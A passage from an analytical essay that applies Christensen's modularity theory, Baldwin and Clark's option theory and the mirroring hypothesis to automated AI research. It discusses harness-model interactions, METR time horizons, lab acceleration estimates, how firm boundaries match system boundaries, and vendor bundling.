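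The best evidence for a separate research service comes from *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta, Oxford and University College London. Research agents can propose many more experiments than they can run, since a single one may take days of computing. The researchers therefore added a component that predicts which proposals are most promising. One version only reads the proposals and earlier results, while the other also runs small pilot experiments.

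They added each version to an existing research agent and tested it on a set of machine-learning research tasks. The average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 with the version that only reads, and to 0.729 with the one that runs pilot experiments. With either version, the agent needed about 15 hours to do as well as the original agent did in 24.

Option theory predicts this gain, because discarding weak candidates with few resources makes the remaining trials more valuable. The component is also a module in the practical sense, because the researchers could add it without retraining the language model inside it. But its interface is wide, since its inputs are plans, code and the results of earlier runs, which make up most of the information available to the research agent. An outside supplier would need access to nearly the whole project.

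In each of these experiments, one team built the whole system. No one has yet compared a continuous research agent with a pipeline in which a different developer had built each stage and optimised it for its particular job. That comparison would be the closest test of Drexler's proposal. The existing studies measure the losses from handovers but include little of the specialisation that is supposed to outweigh them.

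### Swapping the model inside a system

A research system can also be modular in that its owner can replace the model and keep the harness. *Exploring Modularity of Agentic Systems for Drug Discovery* (van Weesep, Genheden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an agent that answers chemistry questions using 17 software tools. The paper compared seven models, three sets of standing instructions and two ways of using the tools. The agent either wrote a program that called the tools or requested one tool at a time in a fixed format. It answered each of 26 questions five times in every arrangement, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

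Agents that wrote programs scored higher on average than agents that requested tools with every model that could do both, by 2.5 to 12.9 points out of 100. But the better approach depended on the question. With all the models, requesting tools worked better for finding the molecular weight of caffeine, and writing programs worked better for finding the weight of a compound described by its chemical structure. New instructions that helped with one question or model made results worse for others, even among models from the same family. The two Llama models produced errors when they tried to request tools in the fixed format. Van Weesep and colleagues concluded that such systems are not inherently modular.

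The best instructions and the best way of using tools changed with the model, which supports that conclusion because a person who swaps the model may have to change other parts too. The wide differences in the models' average scores don't support it, because they alone don't make a system less modular. A computer with a slow processor, for example, is still modular. The study was small, and GPT-4o graded its own answers as well as those of the other models.

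*MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a way to separate these effects. It divides the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and chance differences between repeated runs. Suppose that two models, A and B, each run in two harnesses, X and Y, and that chance plays no role:

| Case | A in X | A in Y | B in X | B in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | 50 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
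| Interacting | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

In the separable case, harness Y adds ten points to either model's score, so one team can choose the harness and another the model. In the interacting case, Y raises model A's score by ten points and lowers model B's by ten, so a team that chose a harness using A would pick the wrong one for B. MedicalHarness reports a "harness share" that adds the harness's own effect to the interaction. In this example, that share is 50% in both cases, although only the first is modular. Judging modularity therefore requires looking at the interaction alone.

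Results for real models resemble the interacting case. *SciWorkBench* (2026) tested four models on scientific work in both Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses. Neither harness was consistently better, and the effect also varied by scientific field. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models on the same benchmark.

Such interactions mean that mixing and matching models and harnesses requires more testing. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses. If model and harness had separate effects on the score, a laboratory could test 16 suitable pairs and calculate the scores of the other 54. With interactions, it has to test all 70. In Baldwin and Clark's formula, the extra testing would reduce the value of replacing either the model or the harness.

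### How much the harness matters

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Papers often present gains of two to four points as meaningful advances in models, so a reader who doesn't know which harness was used can easily mistake its effect for an improvement in the model.

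Some of the larger gaps may have little to do with design. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which five harnesses with the same model differed by up to 27.4 points. But in that comparison, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that connects it to the test, and 73.4% with a complete one. A bad adapter can therefore lower a score more than a poor choice of harness. Researchers have also seldom run the same harness and model twice to see how much scores vary by chance. In the paper's own experiments, no harness led consistently, though the choice of harness did make a difference for particular models.

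On average, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated separate effects for models and harnesses across many benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models differed by 0.451, which is 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses. Models and harnesses could still interact strongly, because a harness that helps one model and hurts another can have an average effect near zero.

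These results suggest that models are imperfect modules. They fail Christensen's predictability condition because nobody can be sure how a new model will perform in a given harness without trying it. But models differ so much that replacing an old one with a much better one will usually be worthwhile, even if the harness suits the new one poorly. Baldwin and Clark expect the freedom to replace a part to be valuable in this situation, provided the owner can test the new combination and go back to the old one.

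Being able to use a weaker model for part of the work seems less valuable. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in teams that did web research. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams that used only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored two points higher.

### Better models and older results

An elaborate harness seems to help less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares SWE-agent, a harness with many special functions, with a much simpler version. On a test of software repair, SWE-agent added 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.1 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The decline was fairly smooth for Alibaba's Qwen models but not for every family. One possible reason is that weak models can't use a complicated harness well and strong ones do almost as well without it, so models in between benefit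 most.

Harness-Bench's results are more mixed. By a lenient measure of success, better models depended less on the choice of harness, with a correlation of −0.73 across the ten models. When only perfect results counted, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.16. Strong models may be able to do most of a task in any harness but still need a suitable one to finish it without mistakes.

Teams of agents also lose some of their advantage as models improve. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, whereas decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents. If the 45% threshold holds even roughly, teams will help on fewer of today's tasks with each new generation of models. However, the single agent's advantage over a pipeline didn't shrink. Tran and Kiela tested several generations of Gemini models without a limit on thinking, and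 the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

All these comparisons keep the tasks the same, but people give better models harder work. Cognition, for example, has extended Devin from jobs that take an afternoon to projects that take a week or need ten separate sets of changes. A manager agent divides these larger projects among copies of Devin. Better models may therefore make division unnecessary for one task while making it practical for a larger one.

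Specific numbers from this research go out of date quickly. The 45% threshold, the best team size and the gain from a particular harness all come from models that laboratories have since replaced. The best models in van Weesep and colleagues' 2025 study were GPT-4o and two versions of Claude Sonnet, but by November 2026 SciWorkBench was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, before Kim and colleagues had finished testing it, so they left it out of two of their six tasks. Cognition also changed its advice after ten months.

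The finding that division helps separable tasks and hurts sequential ones should last longer, because it depends on the tasks as well as the models. The loss at each handover could still change. Kim and colleagues' agents could communicate only in words, and they note that models might one day exchange their internal states directly. Cognition blames its small model's weakness on training and plans to train future models to consult stronger ones. If that works, pipelines could lose less at each handover even if the tasks remain just as interdependent.

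## When automated research is good enough, and for whom

A pipeline that scores four points below a single agent may still be good enough for a buyer who cares more about cost. Christensen's forecast depends on how much performance the customer needs. Research automation is unusual because its main customers, AI laboratories, also make it, and they compete on the models it helps them build.

### Laboratories as their own customers

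Outside buyers don't always get the best version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. The companies also run their models on far more computing than ordinary users can afford. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, top researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. If such a researcher costs $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day, $23,000 is nearly six times the cost of the person. Laboratories want a lot of automated work, but this figure doesn't show whether they would pay extra for a better agent or just run more copies of the same one.

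A laboratory that has to match its strongest rival may never have its demand for performance met. In the chip example, modular circuits became good enough because the available performance grew faster than needs. But this laboratory's needs grow exactly as fast as the best available performance, so a modular design that gives up any performance never becomes sufficient. Thompson's consumers, whose expectations rise with each improvement, are in much the same position.

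Even a system that most people would call fully automated might not be good enough for a company in a close race. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely produce something without people. Its standard for full automation of AI research is much higher. It requires that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. A company in a close race could hardly accept a slowdown of that size, so it would keep its staff.

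Small losses also accumulate, because each round of research improves the tools for the next. Suppose one laboratory uses an integrated agent and improves its models by 10% a month, while another uses modular services and improves its models by 9.5%. After two years, the first laboratory's models are 9.8 times as good as when it started, and the second's are 8.8 times as good. The second laboratory is only about five weeks behind, though. Whether this delay matters depends on how quickly customers move to the best model.

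But unlimited demand isn't enough to keep integrated designs ahead. When customers will pay for any improvement, modular designs lose the advantage of being cheaper, but their advantage from improving faster is at its largest. In the four-component computer, customers paid for every improvement, and integration still won only if its bonus exceeded $25. Integrated agents will stay ahead at the frontier only where designing the parts jointly produces better research.

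### Tasks with a definite standard

A laboratory can want unlimited progress overall and still need only a limited level of performance on each task, such as reproducing a published result. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, an AI system receives the code and data behind a paper and must obtain the same results. According to Anthropic, systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. Once an agent can reproduce a result reliably, a better agent can only do it faster or at lower cost.

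When computing is scarce, laboratories have a reason to use automated tools that are just good enough. An agent that uses a lot of computing to watch training logs leaves less for experiments. If a service that uses less computing passes the same checks, even a laboratory racing its competitors gains by using it, especially since improving a step that isn't the bottleneck doesn't increase the output of a process made up of successive steps. Christensen's law of conservation of modularity likewise implies that the parts that are already good enough should adapt to the parts that aren't.

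In some tasks, one attribute can be fully satisfied while another can always be improved. A kernel that returns the right numbers can't be made more correct, but making it faster always saves money. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these factors depend on how slow the starting code is, but they show that a model can far exceed human performance on a task where the customer would still like more speed.

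### The success rate a task requires

How often an agent has to succeed depends largely on what it costs to find out that it has failed. Suppose a person can do a task in T hours. An agent's attempt uses computing worth c hours of the person's time, and checking the result takes r hours. If the agent has failed, the person does the task after all. With a success rate of p, the expected cost of using the agent is c + r + (1 − p)T, which is less than T if:

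p > (c + r) / T

For an eight-hour task with half an hour's worth of computing and a one-hour check, an agent is good enough if it succeeds more than 19% of the time. If the check takes six hours, it has to succeed more than 81% of the time. The formula assumes that the check catches every failure.

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a task whose results were fairly easy to check. Google engineers left a model running overnight to look for slow code in a program with about 205,000 lines and nearly 17,000 tests. After 11 hours, they reviewed its proposals, accepted two optimisations and rejected four. The program now prepares long sessions about 40% faster. One success in three was good enough because each proposal was an option in Baldwin and Clark's sense, which the engineers could adopt or decline.

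Automatic tests can make checking look like less work than it is. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, asked the maintainers of several programs to judge code changes written by AI agents. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

Checking is hardest when the task is to choose a research direction, because the only thorough check may be to do the research. In that case, checking the choice takes more work than making it (r > T), so no success rate is high enough to justify delegating the choice and then checking it. The laboratory has to either trust the agent's judgment or make the choice itself.

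### What current models can do

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what models can do without help. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

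The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

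Multiplying an AI's time horizon by ten doesn't always take the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

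Many buyers also need an agent that succeeds more than half the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those the same models manage in OpenAI's own work and 41 times those in Google's. Naam's figures imply that the models reach 80% on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Yet Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. A team that can tolerate failure half the time can therefore delegate tasks many times longer than a team that needs 80%.

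Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks people gave these agents were impossible. If more than a fifth were, even a perfect agent would complete less than 80% of them. But benchmarks tend to overstate what agents can do, because their designers choose tasks with clear answers.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures more directly whether work is acceptable. AI agents attempt real paid freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

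By the formula above, 41% is plenty for a client who can recognise bad work at a glance, but far too low for one who can't. The index covers freelance projects, so it is only indirect evidence about AI research. A similar index for research could be based on whether project leaders would build on an agent's result without redoing it.

Models do worst on tasks where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two examples reported by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

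In Anthropic's test of research judgment, Claude Mythos Preview's suggestions beat the researcher's choice in 64% of the moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, suggestions from the models tested were better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the model's suggestions would be better about 42% of the time overall, but nobody knows how common each kind is.

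### How much faster the laboratories are moving

METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. They reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

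Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the basis for the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the redactions also cover its analysis of bottlenecks.

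Google described its own situation differently a month earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI research and development had not accelerated significantly end to end, though some components had been automated with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. At the end of November, however, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

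Both companies track an index of their models' capabilities, so the difference between them may be real. The 88% figure is more useful for judging whether AI's work is good enough. About one change in eight needed no human help, which suggests that AI's code is usable but usually needs some human work. The figure could overstate how often the code needs help if Google's engineers intervene out of habit or because company rules require it.

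At Anthropic, the gains from AI are smaller on measures closer to finished models. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March survey, research staff typically estimated that AI let them produce four times as much. Yet the models are improving only about twice as fast. These figures come from different months, and Anthropic admits that lines of code exaggerate productivity. But option theory predicts some decline of this kind. A team that tries 25 versions of a module instead of three makes about eight times as many attempts, but the expected gain from the best version is only 2.2 times as large (1.97 against 0.89).

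Kwa, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, is more optimistic about individual researchers, and argues that eight times as much code implies more than twice as much research. One commenter on the post points out that if coding takes half of researchers' time and their other work has to keep pace with it, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. So the eightfold increase means either that the other work doesn't have to keep pace or that much of the extra code is worth less. Another commenter's experience supports the second explanation, since their team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Anthropic has also found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

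Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly caused by AI. None of these studies reports whether research agents or narrower services did the automated work, so a speed-up of this size is compatible with either design.

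### Predictions for four kinds of research work

OpenAI distinguishes between carrying out research and directing it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

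The table divides research work more finely and gives the prediction of each theory, along with an observation that would count against it.

| Kind of work | Good enough now? | Christensen's theory predicts | Evidence against Christensen | Option theory predicts | Evidence against option theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and monitoring experiments | Often: agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks | Cheap separate services win | Laboratories keep paying more for a unified agent when a cheaper service passes the same checks | Rival versions add little, because results vary little | Switching between rival services keeps producing large gains |
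| Improving a part that has a clear score | Often better than skilled people, but laboratories want more | Designing several parts together wins | Parts improved separately work as well together as parts designed jointly | Many rival versions of each part win | One agent that redesigns the parts together does better with the same computing |
| Carrying out a project on a given question | Sometimes: 46% of tasks of two to four hours | A unified research agent wins | Separately made services match the agent while laboratories still pay for better results | Running many projects and keeping the best results wins | One long attempt does as well for the same cost |
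| Choosing a research direction | No: people still do it | Whoever has the full context keeps the job | A service that sees only a short summary chooses as well | Trying many directions wins, if laboratories can rank them early and drop the bad ones | Laboratories that do this gain nothing over those that commit to one direction |

Performance also varies within each row. An agent that gets 79% of training-run checks right is good enough if someone can easily recheck its work, but a missed fault can waste weeks of computing on a large run. The second row includes complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI's agents failed 75% of these tasks, according to Udinmwen.

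The second row is the clearest test because the theories' predictions differ on something laboratories can measure. A laboratory could give half its computing to agents that each improve one part and the other half to an agent allowed to change all the parts, then compare the resulting models. Gundlach and colleagues found that separate improvements overlap, but this doesn't settle the question because they didn't measure what joint design could have achieved with the same computing.

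Both theories could be right in the third row. A laboratory could run 50 copies of a unified agent on 50 projects and keep the best results. The work within each project would be integrated, and the laboratory would still have 50 separate options. Here, Christensen's theory applies to the inside of the agent, and option theory applies mostly to the choice between finished projects.

Option theory predicts little about research directions until laboratories can rank them early using few resources, even though results probably vary more across directions than in any other kind of work.

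### Progress that outruns the interfaces

Christensen's modular phase takes time to arrive because engineers have to learn how the parts affect each other, agree on an interface and build products around it. IBM needed several years to develop System/360, whereas AI models' time horizons grew about 27-fold in the 20 months from March 2025.

Suppose a team in March 2025 divided a 27-hour project into one-hour jobs because a model could finish about half of jobs that long. By November 2026, the best public models could finish about half of 27-hour jobs. The 26 handovers would no longer serve their original purpose, but each could still lose information that a later stage needed.

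The value of a standard depends on how long it stays useful. If a standard costs $4 million, takes six months to agree and then saves $1 million a month, it pays for itself by the end of month ten. If new models make its boundaries obsolete at the end of month nine, the team has lost $1 million by adopting it. When every boundary in a project becomes obsolete before its standard pays for itself, the technology changes before the modular phase can begin, and teams will do better to give the whole project to the newest agent.

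This problem mainly affects boundaries that teams drew because models were weak. Boundaries at points where people can check the work stay useful as models improve. Google's engineers didn't have to negotiate a new standard before the overnight run because their program already had thousands of tests. Prime Intellect could try 18 models on one optimiser contest because the contest set a target score that didn't depend on how any of the models worked.

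Better models may also make interfaces easier to build. Anthropic's staff already use Claude to write exploratory tools that nobody would have had time for otherwise, and an agent could also write an adapter that connects two services. Modular designs would take less work, but there would also be less need for a common standard, because a laboratory could connect any two parts with a custom adapter and rewrite it whenever either part changed. Services within one laboratory could then be easy to swap even though an outside supplier had no stable specification to build to.

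A laboratory could find out which interfaces last by recording which ones it has to change each time it replaces a model. If the argument so far is right, the interfaces for kernels and experiment monitoring should last through several generations of models, while those between the stages of a project will need frequent changes. If the project interfaces also last, the loss of performance at handovers, rather than fast progress, is the more likely reason that modular services are kept out of whole projects.

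## Whether the boundaries of firms match the boundaries of AI systems

A research process can be modular even if the industry around it isn't, as when a laboratory connects its own services with custom adapters. Much of the evidence for both theories comes from the histories of firms. That evidence can support a forecast about AI systems only to the extent that the boundaries between firms match the boundaries between parts of the technology.

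### Why firms trade at thin crossing points

Baldwin (2007), in *Where do transactions come from?*, describes production as a network of tasks in which the people doing them pass material, energy and information to one another. Most of these transfers are informal. Turning one into a transaction takes work, because the two sides have to define what is changing hands, count or measure it, and pay for it.

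Baldwin's example is a medieval smithy that sells pot hooks to a kitchen. Each has five people, all of whom pass things to one another, so each has 20 one-way links inside it. The only link between the two is the transfer of the finished hook. Smith and cook both know what a pot hook is, hooks are easy to count, and the cook knows what one is worth. If the smith sold half-finished iron instead, the two sides would have far more to describe, measure and argue about. Baldwin calls the place where the hook changes hands a thin crossing point. Such points lie at the boundaries of modules, and she expects firms to trade there because transaction costs are lowest.

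When a laptop maker buys disk drives, only finished drives move between the two firms' factories, but while both products are being designed, each firm's engineers keep needing design information from the other's. A contract that covers only finished drives lets each firm take advantage of the other. Once the drive maker has paid to design a drive for one particular laptop, the laptop maker can push down the price. If the laptop sells unexpectedly well, the drive maker can demand more for delivering on time. Baldwin concludes that work with dense and complex transfers generally belongs in a "transaction-free zone", such as a single firm.

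Tokens are easy to trade because buyer and seller agree on what a token is, software counts them, and the seller publishes a price. This makes it easy for one firm to sell another the use of a model. A good research question is much harder to sell, because nobody can define it in advance or measure it on delivery.

### How often organisations mirror their products

In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) define mirroring as a match between the technical dependencies among tasks and the ties among the people who do them, such as regular communication, a shared workplace or a common employer. If Bob's task depends on Alice's, but Carol's task depends on neither, Bob and Alice should have a tie and Carol needs none. Mirroring saves attention because people talk mostly to those whose work affects their own.

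A firm may organise itself around its product, or the product may come to resemble the firm. Programmers know the second pattern as Conway's law, after Melvin Conway's 1968 observation that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. A laboratory with separate data and training teams might therefore build separate data and training services, even if the work doesn't divide well that way.

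Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies. In her later retrospective, Baldwin says that mirroring appears in about two-thirds of them. The 68 studies that asked simply whether the pattern was present give a more detailed picture:

| Subject of the studies | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and industries (50 studies) | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
| Open collaborative projects, mostly software (18 studies) | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

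The two-thirds figure describes firms better than the whole sample. Three of the four unmirrored cases among firms also involved software. Mirroring is therefore least reliable in software, the kind of work that AI research most resembles.

The other 74 studies examined how well organisations performed. Of the 64 about firms, 21 described mirrored organisations that did well and ten described unmirrored ones that did badly, as the hypothesis predicts. But in 13 studies unmirrored organisations did well, and in six mirrored ones did badly. Scholars often choose successful companies to study, so these counts can't show which arrangement works better.

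### When firms and technology divide differently

Some mismatches are mistakes. In all ten cases where unmirrored firms did badly, managers had divided the work before anyone understood the hidden dependencies. Colfer and Baldwin contrast Ford, which moved quickly to hand the design of car modules to suppliers and failed, with Hyundai, which went more slowly and appeared to be succeeding.

Other mismatches are deliberate. Two firms can design interdependent parts together if both expect to gain from a long relationship. Chrysler first gave a supplier written specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windscreen wipers. The supplier misunderstood some of them and the design failed. On the second attempt, engineers at the two firms met in person and telephoned each other daily, and the wipers worked. Colfer and Baldwin call this arrangement a relational contract because it depends on trust and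 future business as well as enforceable terms.

A single firm can also build a modular product. Netscape released the code of its Mozilla browser to outside programmers, who rejected it as too complex, so a team inside the company redesigned it in more separable parts. This takes deliberate effort because colleagues who can easily ask each other for help tend to create dependencies, and modules that are separate in the design often merge into one interconnected system.

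Many successful firms choose a middle course, which Colfer and Baldwin call partial mirroring. They buy parts from others but keep the knowledge to design them, as Fujitsu did with disk drives. All 20 studies of firms that did this reported good results, although researchers may have missed failures. Knowledge beyond their own module helps such firms avoid the modularity trap.

Open-source programmers depart furthest from mirroring. People in different countries change the same module on the same day, often coordinating without speaking to each other. Each looks at the current program, changes something, and runs it to see what happens. This works when the code is easy to understand and people can undo a bad change. AI agents that share a code repository could coordinate the same way, whichever company made them.

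A concentrated AI industry is therefore weak evidence that research needs undivided agents, and a fragmented one would be weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Thompson's two views of AI models

In 2024, Ben Thompson compared Google with Amazon in Stratechery. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, runs them in its own cloud and builds its own applications on them. Amazon's Bedrock platform lets customers choose among models from different developers. Thompson expected the modular approach to gain more. He thought models would be treated as commodities because they would differ too little, and that programmers would use them as they use processors, without needing to know how they work inside. In line with Christensen's reasoning, he thought integrated companies such as Google would have the advantage if something close to AGI required every possible optimisation.

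Thompson reached a different view of agents in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 drew little attention when it was released on November 24, 2025. In December, people noticed that it could finish tasks that took hours when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The model was the same, so Thompson attributes the improvement to changes in the harness. He concludes that agents work best when one company designs the model and the harness together, and that Anthropic and OpenAI will be more profitable than he had thought.

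The dates alone can't support this. Users may have needed a few weeks to discover what the new model could do, and Thompson doesn't compare it with a rival's model in the improved harness.

His evidence from Microsoft is better. Microsoft had been telling customers that models were interchangeable, and its Copilot chatbot let it switch between them. But in March 2026 it launched an agent, Copilot Cowork, that was tied to one supplier. The agent, sold as part of a bundle at $99 per user per month, is essentially Anthropic's Claude Cowork with Microsoft's cloud, permissions and company data around it. Microsoft gave up the freedom to switch suppliers, which it valued, and agreed to share revenue with Anthropic. A wish to lock in customers can't easily explain why Microsoft would make itself dependent on a supplier. Haste might explain it, because adopting a working agent is quicker than building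 one that runs on any model.

Copilot Cowork also weakens the inference from interdependent products to integrated firms. If Thompson is right, its model and harness are interdependent, yet one company makes both and another sells the result. This arrangement is closer to Chrysler's second attempt at the wipers than to a mainframe maker that does everything itself.

Thompson had doubts about his thesis within days. One of the podcast topics he and Sharp listed in that week's newsletter was OpenClaw as evidence that the thesis was wrong. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run with models from different companies. If users find it nearly as good as the laboratories' own products, joint design can't be as important as he had argued.

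### Bundling for profit

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, explain the same bundles without assuming that they work better. They argue that the leading companies' models are largely alike and that customers can easily switch between them, often through software that sends each request to whichever provider they choose. Economic theory predicts that firms selling identical products will compete the price down to the cost of making one more unit, which would leave almost no profit from selling tokens.

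The industry would then struggle to recover its investments. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates of $4–8 trillion for AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. At a 5% profit margin, companies would need $16–32 trillion in annual revenue to earn that back in five years. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output.

Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect laboratories to sell products that are harder to replace than a model. A company that uses one agent for a year builds up stored memories, custom instructions and connected files, and its staff learn that agent's habits. Multi-year contracts and prepaid credits make leaving more expensive. The extreme case is a "digital worker" that serves every team and accumulates knowledge nobody has written down. Unless customers can take that knowledge with them, they can't in practice stop using the product. Narayanan and Kapur think Anthropic's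 Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first digital worker from a major company.

The premise that models are interchangeable holds better for routine work than for difficult projects. Narayanan and Kapur point to benchmarks on which the leading models score about the same. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Claude Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra. The experiments on swapping models also showed that a harness can help one model and hurt another. Narayanan and Kapur's forecast could still hold, because it concerns a mature industry in which training no longer brings such rapid gains.

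Their discussion of pricing also shows how hard it would be to sell finished research. Suppose an AI company charges for each customer complaint it resolves. Customers then have a reason to put several problems into one complaint, and the company has a reason to close complaints without fixing them. A research conclusion is even harder to define and check than a resolved complaint. AI companies are therefore likely to keep selling tokens and subscriptions, so buyers will pay for effort and have to judge the results themselves.

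### Separating technical need from commercial motive

Both explanations may be partly true. If an agent's parts must be designed together, customers who insist on separate parts will get worse work. If companies instead bundle the parts mainly for profit, open standards or competition rules could separate them with little loss in performance.

One test is to run two companies' models in both companies' harnesses. Let A and B be the models, and a and b the harnesses that their makers designed for them. The home advantage is:

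H = ½ × [(score of A in a − score of A in b) + (score of B in b − score of B in a)]

Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks in its own harness and 54% in B's, while model B solves 62% in its own and 58% in A's. The home advantage, H, is the average of the two differences, or five points. If A's harness added five points to either model's score, the differences would cancel and H would be zero. SciWorkBench's comparison of Claude Code and Codex suits this calculation, but its lack of a consistent winner doesn't settle whether models do better in their own harnesses, because H could still be large.

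A company can make its model perform better in its own harness than in others by training it mostly there, so such an advantage wouldn't prove that the model and harness must be designed together. To check, the company could train one copy of the model only in its own harness and another copy in several, using the same amount of computing. If both copies do equally well in the company's harness, the model's dependence on that harness was avoidable.

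Contracts offer a second kind of evidence. Selling prepaid credits or barring customers from exporting an agent's stored memories to a rival doesn't make the agent more capable. Companies that rely on such terms plainly have commercial motives, although designing the components together might still have technical benefits.

The most relevant evidence for AI research is what laboratories do in-house, since a company gains nothing by locking in its own staff. If a laboratory's researchers freely combine different harnesses and models while its customers have to buy a fixed bundle, the bundle probably serves a commercial purpose. If the researchers use the same tight combination as customers, it is more plausible that the combination is technically necessary, though the laboratory may just want to avoid maintaining two versions. Narayanan and Kapur's argument is about what laboratories sell,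 so it predicts little about how they will organise their own research.

### The Model Context Protocol as a set of design rules

The closest thing AI agents have to shared design rules is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Connecting 10 applications to 50 tools might take 500 separate connectors without a standard, but with one, developers have to adapt each application and each tool only once, for a total of 60 adaptations.

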